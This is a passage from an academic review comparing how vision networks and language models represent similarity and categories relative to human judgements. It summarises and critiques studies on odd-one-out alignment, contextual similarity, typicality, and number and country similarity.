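They then applied two changes to three types of network, each in a base and a large version. One was a linear transform fitted to people's odd-one-out choices, and the other was further training to classify ImageNet images. The table gives the effects in the last layer, in percentage points.

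| Network | Fitting similarity: agreement with people | Fitting similarity: convexity | Training to classify: agreement with people | Training to classify: convexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | +15.4 | +1.7 | +6.6 | +16.0 |
| ViT large | +13.8 | −1.3 | +10.0 | +9.6 |
| BEiT base | +13.1 | +5.0 | +1.3 | +44.3 |
| BEiT large | +12.4 | +4.0 | −0.7 | +51.5 |
| data2vec base | +13.6 | +3.6 | −7.4 | +26.1 |
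| data2vec large | +13.6 | +5.7 | −6.4 | +14.1 |

Making the networks' similarities more human-like slightly improved the category regions in five of the six networks. Training the networks to classify improved the regions much more, but it made the similarities clearly more human-like in some cases and clearly less so in others. A network's category regions can therefore improve greatly while its similarities become less human-like.

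The benefit of fitting similarity also disappeared in networks that had already had the extra classification training. The transform still raised their agreement with people by 13 points on average, but convexity fell slightly in most of them. A fall in convexity does not necessarily mean a fall in accuracy. The 27 categories were also broad, and people might well use such categories when they pick an odd one out. Convexity could fall more for narrower categories.

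### Keeping close neighbours in place

Fitting a network to people's odd-one-out choices can make it worse at classification. Most triplets contain three quite different objects, so the choices provide plenty of information about how cats, ships and tables should be arranged, but little about how two species of warbler differ. A transform fitted only to these choices could give almost no weight to the features that separate the warblers. Dorszewski and colleagues warn that a network may "unlearn" properties that are needed for classification but not for the similarity task.

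In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler et al. found that transforming a network's representations to fit human choices alone changed the arrangement of close neighbours enough to harm later tasks. They therefore trained the transform to predict people's choices while keeping each image's similarities to nearby images close to their original values. This improved classification from a few examples and the detection of unusual images.

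These results suggest that agreement with people on broad similarities can help classification, as long as the network can still make fine distinctions. They also suggest that a single score for human-like similarity can mislead, because two transforms may predict people's odd-one-out choices about equally well even though only one distinguishes between the warblers.

In 2025, Muttenthaler and a larger team extended the approach in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature*. They trained one model to imitate human similarity judgements, then used it to retrain other networks on far more images than people had judged. The retrained networks matched people better on several similarity tasks and performed better on a range of classification tasks. This is the strongest evidence that bringing a network closer to human similarity judgements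 can also improve its categorization. It does not show that similarity and categorization rest on one metric, because retraining may add broad structure that a classifier can weight differently.

Training on people's category answers can help classifiers too. In earlier work with the CIFAR-10H photographs, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues trained classifiers on the full spread of human answers instead of one correct label per image, so an image that some people called a cat and others a dog counted partly as each. These classifiers generalised better and were more robust.

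### Similarity in context

All of these methods give each image one location, but people's similarity judgements change with the other items present. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, added a context image to the odd-one-out task and let it change the similarities. In their model, the similarity of images i and j in context c is

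s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the transformed embeddings and a small network calculates the weights A_c from the context image.

One of their examples contains a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Suppose the images have these invented scores for how much they show an animal and a vehicle: (1, 0) for the dog, (0, 1) for the canoe and (0.6, 0.8) for the cart. With equal weights, the cart has a similarity of 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If a picture of a deer doubles the weight on animals and halves the weight on vehicles, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out. People shown the deer also chose the canoe as the odd one out.

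The researchers tested three networks and the retrained versions from the 2025 *Nature* paper. The table shows how often each predicted the human answer.

| Network | Embedding alone | With a fixed transform | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, retrained | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, retrained | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
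| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, retrained | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Retraining on human similarity improved all three networks. It helped ViT most, a classifier that had started only a little above the 33% expected from guessing. For DINOv2 and SigLIP, a linear transform of the original embedding did slightly better than retraining, perhaps because the researchers had fitted the transform to this task. For ViT, the transform did much worse than retraining, so the original embedding may have lacked information that people use or held it in a form that a linear transform could not recover.

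Context added another 7 to 10 points in every row. The reweighting view predicts this kind of result, but the model can stretch the space in any direction, whereas theories of human attention usually assume that people can stretch only certain dimensions.

The gain from context is harder to interpret because of how Born and colleagues built the task. They took the trials from Roads and Love's dataset, in which people chose the two images most similar to a central one. The central image became the context, and the two chosen images and one rejected image became the triplet. The rejected image counted as the odd one out, although nobody had judged which of the three was odd. A model could therefore find the answer by picking the image least like the context, even if the similarities among the three images in the triplet never changed. The models without context could not do this because they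 never received the central image. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen images are more like each other than like the rejected one. Asking people to judge the same triplet with different context images would be a better test.

### One change that helps with both tasks

A representation might become more human-like without any training on human judgements if it had to support many different categories. Demircan, Binz and colleagues tested this idea with four existing vision networks in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026). They used a separate network to generate 7,251 training tasks, each based on a concept such as fabric items or small animals. A model saw a sequence of images from one task, guessed whether each image belonged to the concept, and was given the correct answer after each guess. The concept changed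 from sequence to sequence, so the model had to keep learning new categories from a few examples.

The researchers kept only the model's first step, a linear transform of the original embedding. This transform improved predictions of people's odd-one-out choices for all four networks. On a second set of triplets, it usually helped even when all three images came from the same class, which suggests that it did not sacrifice fine distinctions for broad ones.

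The researchers also used data from 91 people who had learned a hidden category rule, such as whether an object was metallic, over 120 trials. For each person, they fitted a simple classifier to the feedback received so far and used it to predict the person's next answer. The transformed features predicted answers better than the original ones for all four networks. In a similar experiment where people learned which objects earned rewards, the transformed features improved predictions for only two of the networks.

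The same transform improved predictions of both similarity and category learning, although the researchers had fitted it to neither. This is good evidence for a shared representation. But similarity was the cosine between two embeddings, which weights every dimension equally, while the classifier learned a separate weight for each dimension from the feedback. The result is therefore at least as consistent with a shared space whose weights depend on the task as with a fixed metric.

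Practice with many concepts did not produce the improvement by itself. When the researchers trained a model on the same concepts without making it learn each one afresh, its features usually predicted people's judgements less well. Tasks based on textures and parts of objects also worked less well than those based on high-level concepts. The concepts came from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, so the method used no human similarity judgements, but human language still influenced which concepts it included.

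### Extending a new word

*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) examines how well distances in vision networks predict which objects people will call by a new name. The data came from 520 adults in earlier experiments by Molly Lewis and Michael Frank. Each adult learned a word from one Dalmatian, three Dalmatians, three dogs of different breeds, three different animals, or a similar set of other objects. They then chose which of 24 pictures the word also applied to.

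Distance from the average of the examples partly predicted which pictures people chose. Among pictures from the same domain as the examples, such as animals, people were less likely to choose the more distant ones, and this held for all eight trained networks. But the choice of examples had an effect that distance did not capture. After three examples of one narrow kind, such as Dalmatians, people extended the word to 1.1% of the pictures that matched only the broad category. After three varied examples, they extended it to 77.5%. In the network that Vera analysed most closely, the average distance of these pictures from the examples hardly differed between the two conditions (0.892 and 0.845).

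Tenenbaum and Griffiths's theory can explain this difference. Three Dalmatians would be a strange sample if the word meant "animal", so people infer a narrow meaning. A boundary that widens with the spread of the examples might also explain it, as it did for pizzas and quarters. Vera's main measure did not account for spread, but replacing it with distances to the individual examples did not remove the effect.

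However, distance fails less completely than the percentages suggest. Vera also looked for a single cut-off distance that would reproduce people's answers in both conditions. The best one on any trained network produced a rise of about 67 percentage points between narrow and varied examples, compared with 76 for adults, a difference of about one of the 12 test pictures. This comparison was exploratory, and a better measure of distance might close the gap.

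Vera also taught words to artificial learners that stored the average embedding of five examples per word. Some words covered two categories, such as cats and dogs, or frogs and trucks. The learners named new images correctly 84.7% of the time when the two categories were close together in the embedding, and 53.0% when they were far apart. A gap like this is nearly guaranteed for a learner that names images by distance.

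Human similarity judgements did not reliably predict the learners' errors, though the samples are too small to show whether the two are related. On the odd-one-out data from THINGS, categories that people found less alike were not reliably harder to combine under one word (a partial correlation of −0.10 over 61 pairs of categories). On Roads and Love's data the correlation was −0.41, but with only 32 pairs it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The networks' distances did correlate with human similarity, so even a clear match between two sets of distances may not predict which categories a learner will confuse.

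### What a correlation with people can establish

Vera included an untrained network with random weights. Its distances correlated with human similarity at only 0.11 in two datasets, while seven of the eight trained networks reached 0.39 to 0.70. But its correlation with the confusions between categories in CIFAR-10H was 0.53, higher than that of one trained network (0.44). Evidently, a network's structure alone can capture some of what makes images confusable, perhaps because ships and planes often appear against blue backgrounds. A positive correlation with human judgements therefore needs to be compared with an untrained baseline before it counts as evidence that training has produced human-like representations.

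Even strong agreement with human judgements may not show which representation is right. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks with the same design but different training. Four had learned either to identify people or to reconstruct images, from either photographs or synthetic faces. One had learned to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a synthetic face, and another to recognise everyday objects. In all, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked.

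With randomly chosen synthetic faces seen from the front, no network predicted people's judgements reliably better than another. Clear differences appeared when the researchers looked for pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed most. For synthetic faces, the best networks included the one that recovered the causes of the image. For realistic faces, the network trained to identify people in photographs did best. Across all the tests, these two and the object classifier predicted people's judgements about equally well, and better than the other networks.

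Training a network to tell individuals apart can produce fairly human-like similarities between faces, but so can other kinds of training. No network matched people's judgements as closely as the consistency of those judgements would allow. Guo and colleagues also found that the layer that best matched people changed with the type of face, so no single layer provided a metric that worked for all types.

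A high overall correlation can also hide a missing dimension. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, point out that a dog may be closer to a cow than to a car because dogs and cows are both alive, have similar shapes, or share something else, and that we can't tell which from the distances alone. In their simulations, comparing whole tables of similarities often failed to detect dimensions that explained little of the variance. Separating the tables into dimensions first made these weaker dimensions easier to find.

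A category boundary can depend on a dimension that contributes little to similarity judgements. Suppose that one feature accounts for 5% of the variance in people's similarity judgements and is unrelated to everything else. A network that lacks this feature but reproduces the rest perfectly would still correlate with people at √0.95, or about 0.97. If the feature were the grouping of the legs in the Liège shapes, the network would be unable to tell the two categories apart despite this high correlation.

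## Language models asked for similarity and for categories

Researchers can measure similarity in a language model in two ways. They can ask it how similar a jug is to a bottle, which gives its prompted similarity, or compare its embeddings of the two words, which gives its embedding similarity. With a vision network, they have to compute similarity from embeddings. A language model's categories can also come from either its answers or its embeddings. If the two kinds of similarity disagree, a mismatch between similarity and categories could depend on which kind the researcher used.

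### Prompted answers and embeddings

Prompting works with any model, including those whose developers keep the internal states private. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes maps built from GPT-4's similarity ratings of colours, which resembled maps built from people's ratings even though the model had learned mostly from text. But answers depend on how the question is worded and on how the developer trained the model to respond. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4 replied cautiously when asked directly whether women are poor at management, but linked "Julia" with words like "home" and "Ben" with words like "office" in an association task. Psychologists have the same problem with people, which is one reason they use indirect measures.

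Similarity measured from embeddings does not depend on how a similarity question is worded, but the researcher has to choose a layer, a distance measure and the text to embed. The embeddings may also contain information that the model does not use when it answers.

In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues compared the two measures in the same models. They used 2,539 sets of three words for which at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. The embedding choice was the word whose embedding had the higher cosine similarity to the third word's. The table shows how often each measure matched the majority's choice, for models trained to follow instructions. Each model's name ends with its size in billions of parameters.

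| Model | Embeddings | Prompted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma2-9B | 82% | 83% |

The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The smallest models' embeddings matched people about as well as another person would, while the models' answers were no better than guesses. The embedding figures are slightly too high because they come from each model's best layer, chosen using the same words, but that cannot explain a gap of more than 30 points. A small model may give inconsistent answers about similarity and categories simply because it is bad at answering questions.

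High agreement can also hide a difference in what counts as similar. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose the associated word, "meow", but the embeddings of every model without instruction training placed the other animal, "rat", closer. For this set of words, the models' similarity follows the category of animals better than people's does. Linhardt and colleagues point out that the task does not specify which type of similarity to use, so neither answer is wrong.

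### Several tasks for the same model

If a model has one underlying metric, different similarity tasks should reveal roughly the same structure. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They mapped these items using three tasks: listing features, choosing which of two words was more similar to a third, and rating pairs from 1 to 7. The feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other judgements from people in the United States.

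The human maps agreed well across languages and tasks. Feature lists shared 96% of their variance with the three-word choices and 84% with the pair ratings, and the choices and ratings shared 72%. The maps from GPT-3, then one of the most capable models, agreed less. Its pair ratings shared less than half their variance with either of its other maps. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable core of concepts, whereas a language model represents a word differently depending on the surrounding text.

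The contrast is weaker than the paper's title implies. GPT-3's feature lists and three-word choices shared 72% of their variance, the same as the lowest human figure, so the inconsistency came mainly from its pair ratings. Half the items were tools and half were animals, and any task that separates those two groups will produce fairly similar maps. People also look less consistent within narrower categories, as in their judgements about vegetables and the made-up enzyme.

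GPT-3 is also several generations old, so these figures are not a guide to current models. None of the tasks required a category judgement.

### One set of embeddings for both tasks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used the same embeddings to predict both similarity judgements and categories. They gave LLaMA3-70B, an openly available model, a series of descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the word for what it described. The series ended with a new description and an arrow, and the researchers took the embedding at that arrow, just before the model produced the word. A description avoids the ambiguity of a word like "bat".

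The embeddings depended on the preceding examples, but less so as the number of examples increased. The similarities between concepts after one example correlated at 0.800 with those after 120 examples. After 24 examples, the correlation was 0.970. This partly answers Suresh and colleagues' worry about context, although it shows stability across sets of examples, not across tasks.

The table compares the model with FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding.

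| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings of word pairs | 0.776 | 0.464 |
| Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Concepts placed in the right category | 90.6% | 77.9% |

Disagreement between people limits the odd-one-out score to about 68%. LLaMA3-70B did worst when people's choices depended on colour, which is unsurprising for a model trained only on text.

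To classify concepts, the researchers averaged the embeddings of each category's members, leaving out the concept they were testing, and assigned that concept to the category with the nearest average. With 24 examples in the prompt, this method correctly classified 90.64% of 962 concepts in 23 categories, such as animals, tools and vehicles. An exemplar version, which used the concept's average similarity to the individual members of each category, correctly classified about 87%.

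Xu and colleagues seem to have used the same similarity measure for both tasks. They mainly used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the numbers in two embeddings and ignores their size, because it matched people's similarity ratings better than cosine did (0.771 against 0.705, with 48 examples). The exemplar version uses an exponential function to convert one minus this similarity into support for each category, much as the generalized context model does. The prototype version presumably uses the same measure.

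One minus a rank correlation is not strictly a metric, because it can give a distance of zero between different points, such as (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 30), whose values have the same order. But the same measure predicted both kinds of judgement fairly well, with no change of weights between tasks. This is the best evidence among these language-model studies for something like a fixed metric.

The test was also easy for that view to pass. The researchers removed concepts that belonged to more than one category, the ones most likely to be near a boundary. The remaining categories were broad, and even FastText got more than three-quarters of the concepts right. Dictionary-style descriptions often name the kind of thing they describe, so some may have revealed the category. A model could do well on this test and still have similarities and categories that conflict for whales or tomatoes.

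### Groupings without typicality

A prototype model with a fixed metric uses the same distance to decide whether a robin is a bird and how typical a bird it is. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found that language models' embeddings did much better at category membership than at typicality. They tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg.

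The researchers sorted the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored how well the clusters matched those categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Every model scored above chance, typically about 0.55 at its best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, so larger size evidently does not guarantee more human-like groupings.

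The typicality test compared people's ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models designed to generate text. By contrast, people's typicality ratings predicted category membership well in McCloskey and Glucksberg's data.

The typicality test, though, compares "robin" with the word "bird", whereas a prototype model compares it with the centre of the category's members, so the test is not quite a test of prototypes. The word "bird" appears in many contexts where "robin" does not, so it may lie far from that centre. The correlations show that similarity to a category's name is a poor measure of typicality in these models, but distance from the average member might be a better one.

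The layers that grouped items best tended to have weaker typicality correlations than the models' input embeddings. Distances between items differ from layer to layer, so the best distances for grouping items are apparently not the best for judging how typical they are. This is some evidence against a single metric, but most of the typicality correlations were very low, and the differences between them were mostly small.

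Shani and colleagues also argue that the models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from their category's centre)

where I(X; C) is the information that an item's category gives about which item it is, β weights the second term, and a lower L is better. The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories. But the clustering method, k-means, works by reducing the squared distances in the second term, and the researchers measured those distances in the model's own embeddings. People's categories were therefore at a disadvantage from the start. The result shows that people do not divide these items where k-means would, but it is weak evidence that they value something other than efficiency.

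The clustering scores cannot be compared directly with Xu and colleagues' 90.64%, because they gave their classifier concepts already sorted into categories and it only had to place one more. Shani and colleagues' clustering had to find the categories without labels. The colour studies had a similar gap between placing boundaries around known prototypes and finding the prototypes.

### When is 231 similar to 331?

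When language models are prompted to rate similarity, their ratings can mix several kinds of likeness. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found this with whole numbers in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then predicted the ratings from the difference between the numbers' magnitudes on a roughly logarithmic scale and from their edit distance, the fewest digits that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one number into the other.

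The number 331 is closer in magnitude to 357 (a difference of 26) than to 231 (a difference of 100), but closer in edit distance to 231 (one edit) than to 357 (two edits).

The models used both distances. The researchers also tried prompts that marked the numbers as integers or as strings of text, using the programming terms int() and str() respectively. The table gives the percentage of variance explained, averaged over the six models.

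| Prompt | Both distances | Magnitude alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No type given | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| int() | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| str() | 62% | 41% | 31% |

The change in wording shifted the balance between the two distances in the direction the reweighting view predicts, but both still affected the models' answers. The models still responded to digits when prompted to treat the numbers as integers, whereas one of Nosofsky's participants gave no weight to angle when only size mattered.

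This can cause practical mistakes. The researchers also asked models which of two test tubes had a concentration more similar to a target, using sets of numbers like 331, 231 and 357. Some models answered incorrectly because they favoured the number with matching digits.

Numbers would suit a comparison of similarity judgements and categorisation, though Marjieh and colleagues did not ask for categories. A model might rate 331 as more similar to 231 than to 357, yet correctly say that 331 and 357 are above 300 and 231 is not. Magnitude alone decides the category, so the researcher would know which dimension the model should use.

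### Asymmetry from sets of points

Distances between single embeddings, one for each country, cannot reproduce the asymmetries that Tversky found. Kaushik and Thompson (2024), in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, avoided this by representing each country as a set of points. They asked ChatGPT for 50 phrases about each country and turned every phrase into an embedding with BERT. The distance from country X to country Y is then

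d(X, Y) = max over x in X of [min over y in Y of d(x, y)]

This measure, the directed Hausdorff distance, is the largest distance from any phrase about X to its closest phrase about Y.

Suppose that the phrases about a well-known country lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and those about a little-known one lie at 0 and 1. The distance from the well-known country to the little-known one is 4, because the closest match for the phrase at 5 is at 1. The distance in the other direction is 0, because every phrase has an exact match. The little-known country is therefore more similar to the well-known one than the well-known one is to it, as in Tversky's experiments. The extra phrase plays the same role as a distinctive feature in the contrast model.

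Kaushik and Thompson compared the method's predictions with ratings from 198 people of 167 pairs of countries, each presented in both orders. The predicted asymmetries correlated with people's more strongly than did those from an earlier method based on the probability that one word brings another to mind. The result depended on the prompt for the phrases. Asking for a balanced description of the country predicted overall similarity better, while asking for everything great about it predicted asymmetry better. The researchers do not know why. The difference may not be reliable, because each pair had only about 11 ratings in each order.

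The evidence on the triangle inequality is less convincing. The new method predicted how close sets of three countries came to violating it, and these predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.446, compared with 0.433 for the earlier method and 0.351 for single embeddings. But the directed Hausdorff distance always obeys the inequality. Every phrase about X has a match in Y within d(X, Y), and that match has its own match in Z within d(Y, Z), so the distance from X to Z cannot exceed d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z). Any violation the model predicts must therefore come from how the researchers converted distance into similarity.

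They also tried to explain why a pair of countries can seem both more similar and more different than another pair. They added a second measure, meant to capture overlap, which reverses the order of the maximum and the minimum. They report that a combination of the two measures explained 96.5% of the variance in the sum of people's similarity and difference ratings, which seems too high for ratings from so few people. The regression line may have been forced through zero. The combined measure and the summed ratings should both usually be near 1, so such a line would fit closely even if they were unrelated.

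The method still shows that asymmetric judgements are compatible with a metric at a lower level. It uses ordinary Euclidean distance between phrases, and the asymmetry comes from how the formula combines those distances. Human asymmetries therefore rule out a simple distance between whole concepts, but not a metric space of the things people know about those concepts.

### A benchmark of everyday comparisons

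Search engines and recommendation systems often use dedicated embedding models, which are built mainly to place similar items close together. Li, Groos and Bent (2026) tested 12 such models in *Aligned Machine*. The researchers showed 115 people two pairs of items at a time, as words, images or a mixture, and asked which pair was more similar. They counted the pair with the higher cosine similarity as a model's choice.

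The seven text models agreed with people on 57–69% of comparisons, and the five text-and-image models agreed on 52.2–56.5%. Guessing would give 50%. The two ranges are not directly comparable because the text models judged only words. But the text-and-image models did worst on words, where some fell below 50%, and best on pairs of images, where they agreed with people on 58.5–63.5% of comparisons.

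The low scores may be due to the questions as much as to the models. The researchers paired words at random, so many comparisons must have been between two pairs with little in common. People hardly agreed with each other either. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.056 on comparisons that two people had judged and 0.077 on those that three had judged. Almost all of these comparisons probably mixed words and images, because the researchers collected only 917 judgements for 672 mixed comparisons but about nine for each comparison of words. The low scores on mixed comparisons are therefore the hardest to interpret, while the results for words deserve more trust.

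### Testing a model on conflicting cases

None of these studies gave a model items chosen so that similarity and category judgements would conflict, as Rips did with the round object between a quarter and a pizza in size. Asking a model Rips's own questions would be a poor test, because its training data probably includes descriptions of the experiment, and conflicting answers could be a repetition of the published result. Changing the objects would help only if the model did not recognise the pattern.

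The word-pair ratings that Xu and colleagues used cause a similar problem, because they are freely available online and a model may have been trained on them. Shani and colleagues had to digitise their typicality ratings from old studies themselves, so those ratings are less likely to have been copied in bulk.

New categories would be safer. A researcher could describe invented objects in words, giving each an inconspicuous feature that determines its category and a conspicuous one that usually goes with it, like the legs and tops of the shapes from Liège. The model would learn the categories from labelled examples, then judge objects in which the two features conflict. The researcher could ask about similarity in one conversation and category in another, giving the model the same examples in both. This would avoid Estes and Hampton's objection to asking both questions together, while still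 testing a single model.

With an open model, the researcher could also record the embeddings during both tasks. If the answers conflicted, the researcher could use the embeddings to test whether the same distances, with different weights, predicted both. The questions would need to be repeated in several wordings, because a conflict that appeared with "similar" but not with "alike" would be an effect of the prompt's wording.
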